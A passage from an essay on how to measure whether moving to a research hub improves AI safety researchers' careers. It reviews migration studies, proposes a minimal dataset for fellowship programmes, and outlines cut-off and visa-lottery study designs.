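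The paper's summary misleadingly says that migrants to the United States are up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries, and the summary of the published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2022), makes the same claim. In the working paper, the sixfold figure is for speaking at the Congress and comes from the comparison with stayers. The citation results imply that migrants to the United States produced only 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as migrants elsewhere.

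Two medallists with equal scores at 17 may differ a great deal at 22, when one is absorbed in research and the other has gone into banking. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that talent or motivation beyond the score could explain part of the gap. Timing is also a problem, because they recorded where people worked in 2016 but counted papers from their whole careers. A mathematician who became famous in Budapest and then accepted a chair at Princeton would count as a migrant, with all the Budapest papers included, just as the 120 hired applicants count as successful movers.

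Agarwal and colleagues could trace only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest still lived in their home countries. This probably widened the gap further, because mathematicians who publish little are harder to find. Suppose 100 medallists at home average 60 citations, and 80 untraced medallists average 5, wherever they live. Counting all 180 as stayers lowers the stayers' average from 60 to about 36. Assuming that fellows who didn't answer an alumni survey had gone home would be the same mistake.

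The project also produced some of the best evidence on how money affects who moves. In a separate survey of 610 participants, 66% of those from developing countries had wanted to study in the United States, and 25% did. Of the developing-country participants who hadn't applied to an American university, 57% said tuition or living costs were a very important reason, while only about 11–15% of participants said the same of the immigration climate. When asked to choose between a famous university without funding and a somewhat lower-ranked one with it, 81% of those from developing countries chose the one with funding. Many people stay because they can't pay to leave, and the scholarships that let some of them go may be awarded to the strongest candidates.

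The published version adds that most of the productivity gap was between academics in the United States and academics who had stayed at home. Differences in who became an academic mattered less. A study of AI safety should also separate getting a research post from doing better research, because a move could help with one and not the other.

### Another country is not the same as a hub

Neither project compared cities. Fulbright students who stayed in Kansas and those who stayed in Berkeley both count as living in the United States. If Ifeoma does better after moving from Lagos to London, she may have gained from living in a richer country, from living in a hub, or from both. Separating these effects would require comparing her with someone who moved from Lagos to Leeds as well as someone who stayed in Lagos. A researcher who moves from Leeds to London stays in the same rich country, and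 the results for Fulbright students from rich countries give little reason to expect a large gain.

Olympiad participants born in low-income countries go on to write 34% fewer mathematics papers and receive 56% fewer citations than equally talented people from high-income countries (IMF, 2021). People don't choose where they are born, so this gap isn't caused by ambitious people choosing to move. But it reflects every difference between rich and poor countries, from universities to family income, and distance from a research hub is at most one of them.

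The Fulbright students had also spent years at American universities before they left. They knew an adviser and fellow students there, which makes them more like Mateus than Jana. Most had graduated by 2000, when distant colleagues had to rely on email and expensive flights to work together, so a scientist sent home today might lose less.

### Why AI safety has no equivalent

Economists could find hundreds of Fulbright students in one set of printed directories, but AI safety cohorts are often too small to compare by location, as with the 36 MATS extension fellows. Combining several years would give a larger sample, but the programmes change over time. AI Safety Camp moved online, and SPAR more than doubled its applications in six months. Until 2026, each mentor-led research stream at MATS reviewed its own applicants. For the summer 2026 cohort, according to the unsigned analysis of MATS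 admissions, a central process scored applicants first. Someone admitted in 2024 might have been rejected in 2026 with the same application.

Privacy limits what programmes can publish about small groups, such as the three unemployed MATS fellows. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* shares its 647 profiles case by case because they contain personal information, and people outside the major safety organisations are asked to explain how they will use the data. The paper also has no formal definition of working in AI safety, so another researcher could use the same profiles and reach a different estimate of how many alumni stay in the field.

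Most of the published figures come from the programmes or from people they paid. The programmes know their alumni best, but they also have to persuade funders that the training works. Funders are more likely to ask how many alumni found jobs than how many did so without moving, so staff have little reason to look up where alumni live.

The easiest obstacle to remove would be the lack of a common record of where people lived before, during and after a programme. Applications usually include a current address, but programmes don't publish results by location. On LinkedIn, remote staff may list their employer's city instead of their own. Kahn and MacGarvie reconstructed careers from web searches, allowing 20 minutes per person. At that pace, searching for all 446 MATS alumni counted in January 2026 would take about 150 hours.

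### A minimum dataset

Programmes could avoid most of that searching by asking a few questions at fixed times. The following questions would be enough for a fair first comparison.

| What to record | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied, including people turned down | At application | To calculate rates and find a comparison group |
| Country, and whether the person lives in the Bay Area, London or elsewhere | Two years before applying, at application, during the programme, and one, two and three years after it | To separate stayers, visitors, movers and people who returned |
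| Month of each move and each job offer | At every follow-up | To see which came first |
| Right to work in the United States and Britain | At application | To separate visa problems from distance |
| Papers, years of research and application score | At application | To compare people with similar records |
| Savings and caring duties, in broad bands | At application, optional | To allow for two common reasons for staying |
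| Paid posts, grants, papers and invitations | One, two and three years after the programme | To measure the outcomes |
| Source of each answer, with "unknown" as a permitted value | Every time | To avoid treating missing people as stayers |

Rejected applicants have little reason to answer a questionnaire three years later. A small payment would help, and so would asking at the start for permission to look up their public profiles. Kairos could add the questions to Talent Commons.

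A university could hold the records for several programmes and publish only totals for groups of at least ten. It wouldn't need anyone's street address, or even their city if they live outside a hub. This would protect fellows' privacy better than a public spreadsheet of LinkedIn profiles, and the programmes would no longer be the only ones analysing their own results.

### Applicants just above and below a line

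The dataset would allow better studies, because some people move or stay for reasons that have little to do with their ability. One study could follow applicants just above and below the cut-off for a programme or grant. If there are 50 places, the applicant ranked 50th is probably very similar to the one ranked 51st, so a later gap in outcomes across many such pairs is likely to come from getting a place.

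*Money to move* (Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin, 2020) used this design to study 1,132 applicants for Swiss grants that pay for up to three years of research abroad. Near the cut-off, winners were 47 percentage points more likely than losers to be abroad in the first year. The gap fell to 24 points in the fifth year and, for the earliest applicants, to about zero in the seventh. Winners published in better journals and found more new co-authors, but they didn't publish significantly more papers or become professors significantly more often.

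Studies of similar grants have had mixed results. *Getting off to a flying start?* (van Honk, van Houten and colleagues, 2022) examined a Dutch grant for up to two years abroad and found no significant difference in papers, citations or number of co-authors over five years. *Expanding Horizons* (Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz) found that winners of the European Union's Marie Curie grants branched out into new topics. All three grants pay for a temporary stay, so the studies are a better guide to what Mateus gained than to what a permanent move would do for Jana.

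MATS seems well suited to the design, but not at the cut-off that decides which applicants its mentors see. For summer 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants, sent roughly the 600 highest scorers to mentors and made about 120 offers. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had passed the cut-off in the usual way in the main technical track, so scoring just above it made little difference to an applicant's chance of a place. Staff also let some applicants through by other routes, such as a strong coding test.

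The better cut-off is in each mentor's ranked list, between the last applicant who got an offer and the first on the waiting list. With 80 people on each side, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 22 percentage points in later employment. Analysts should keep waiting-list applicants in that group even if they later get a place, because those who wait and then accept may be especially keen.

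The main weakness of this comparison is that it would measure the combined effect of MATS's mentoring, stipend and reputation and of ten weeks in a hub. The study by Baruffaldi and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem, since winners received both money and a reason to leave. To measure the effect of location alone, a funder could offer relocation grants to applicants above a cutoff and give those just below it the same amount to keep working at home.

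### People whose visas came through and people whose didn't

The other approach compares researchers who wanted to move and got a visa with those who wanted to move but didn't get one. It works best when visas are allocated at random. In *The Roots of Global Wage Gaps*, Clemens (2010) studied software workers in India whose employer had applied for American visas for them when the authorities were choosing among applications at random. Working outside India raised the same person's wage about sixfold. In *Why Do Programmers Earn More in Houston Than Hyderabad?* (Clemens, 2013), the workers who won and lost the visa lottery belonged to the same teams and made the same product, so differences in skill or technology couldn't explain most of the wage gap.

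An AI safety version could follow foreign researchers whose American employers entered them in the lottery for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. Comparing the later papers, co-authors and invitations of winners and losers would show what the winners gained from living near their colleagues. The study would need several years of entrants from many employers, who would have to agree to share the names of everyone they entered, including those who lost.

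The draw has recently become less useful for this purpose. Until 2026 every entrant had an equal chance, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), which took effect on 27 February 2026, people in better-paid jobs have better odds. Senior researchers will win more often, so a simple comparison of winners with losers would again mix the effects of experience with those of location. Analysts would have to compare people at the same wage level or use only the earlier draws.

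The main weakness is that everyone in the draw already has an employer, so the study could show whether living near colleagues helps someone who has been hired, but not whether living in Brno makes it harder for Jana to get hired. Another weakness is that some losers would join their employer's London office, so comparing them with the winners in San Francisco would measure the difference between two hubs.
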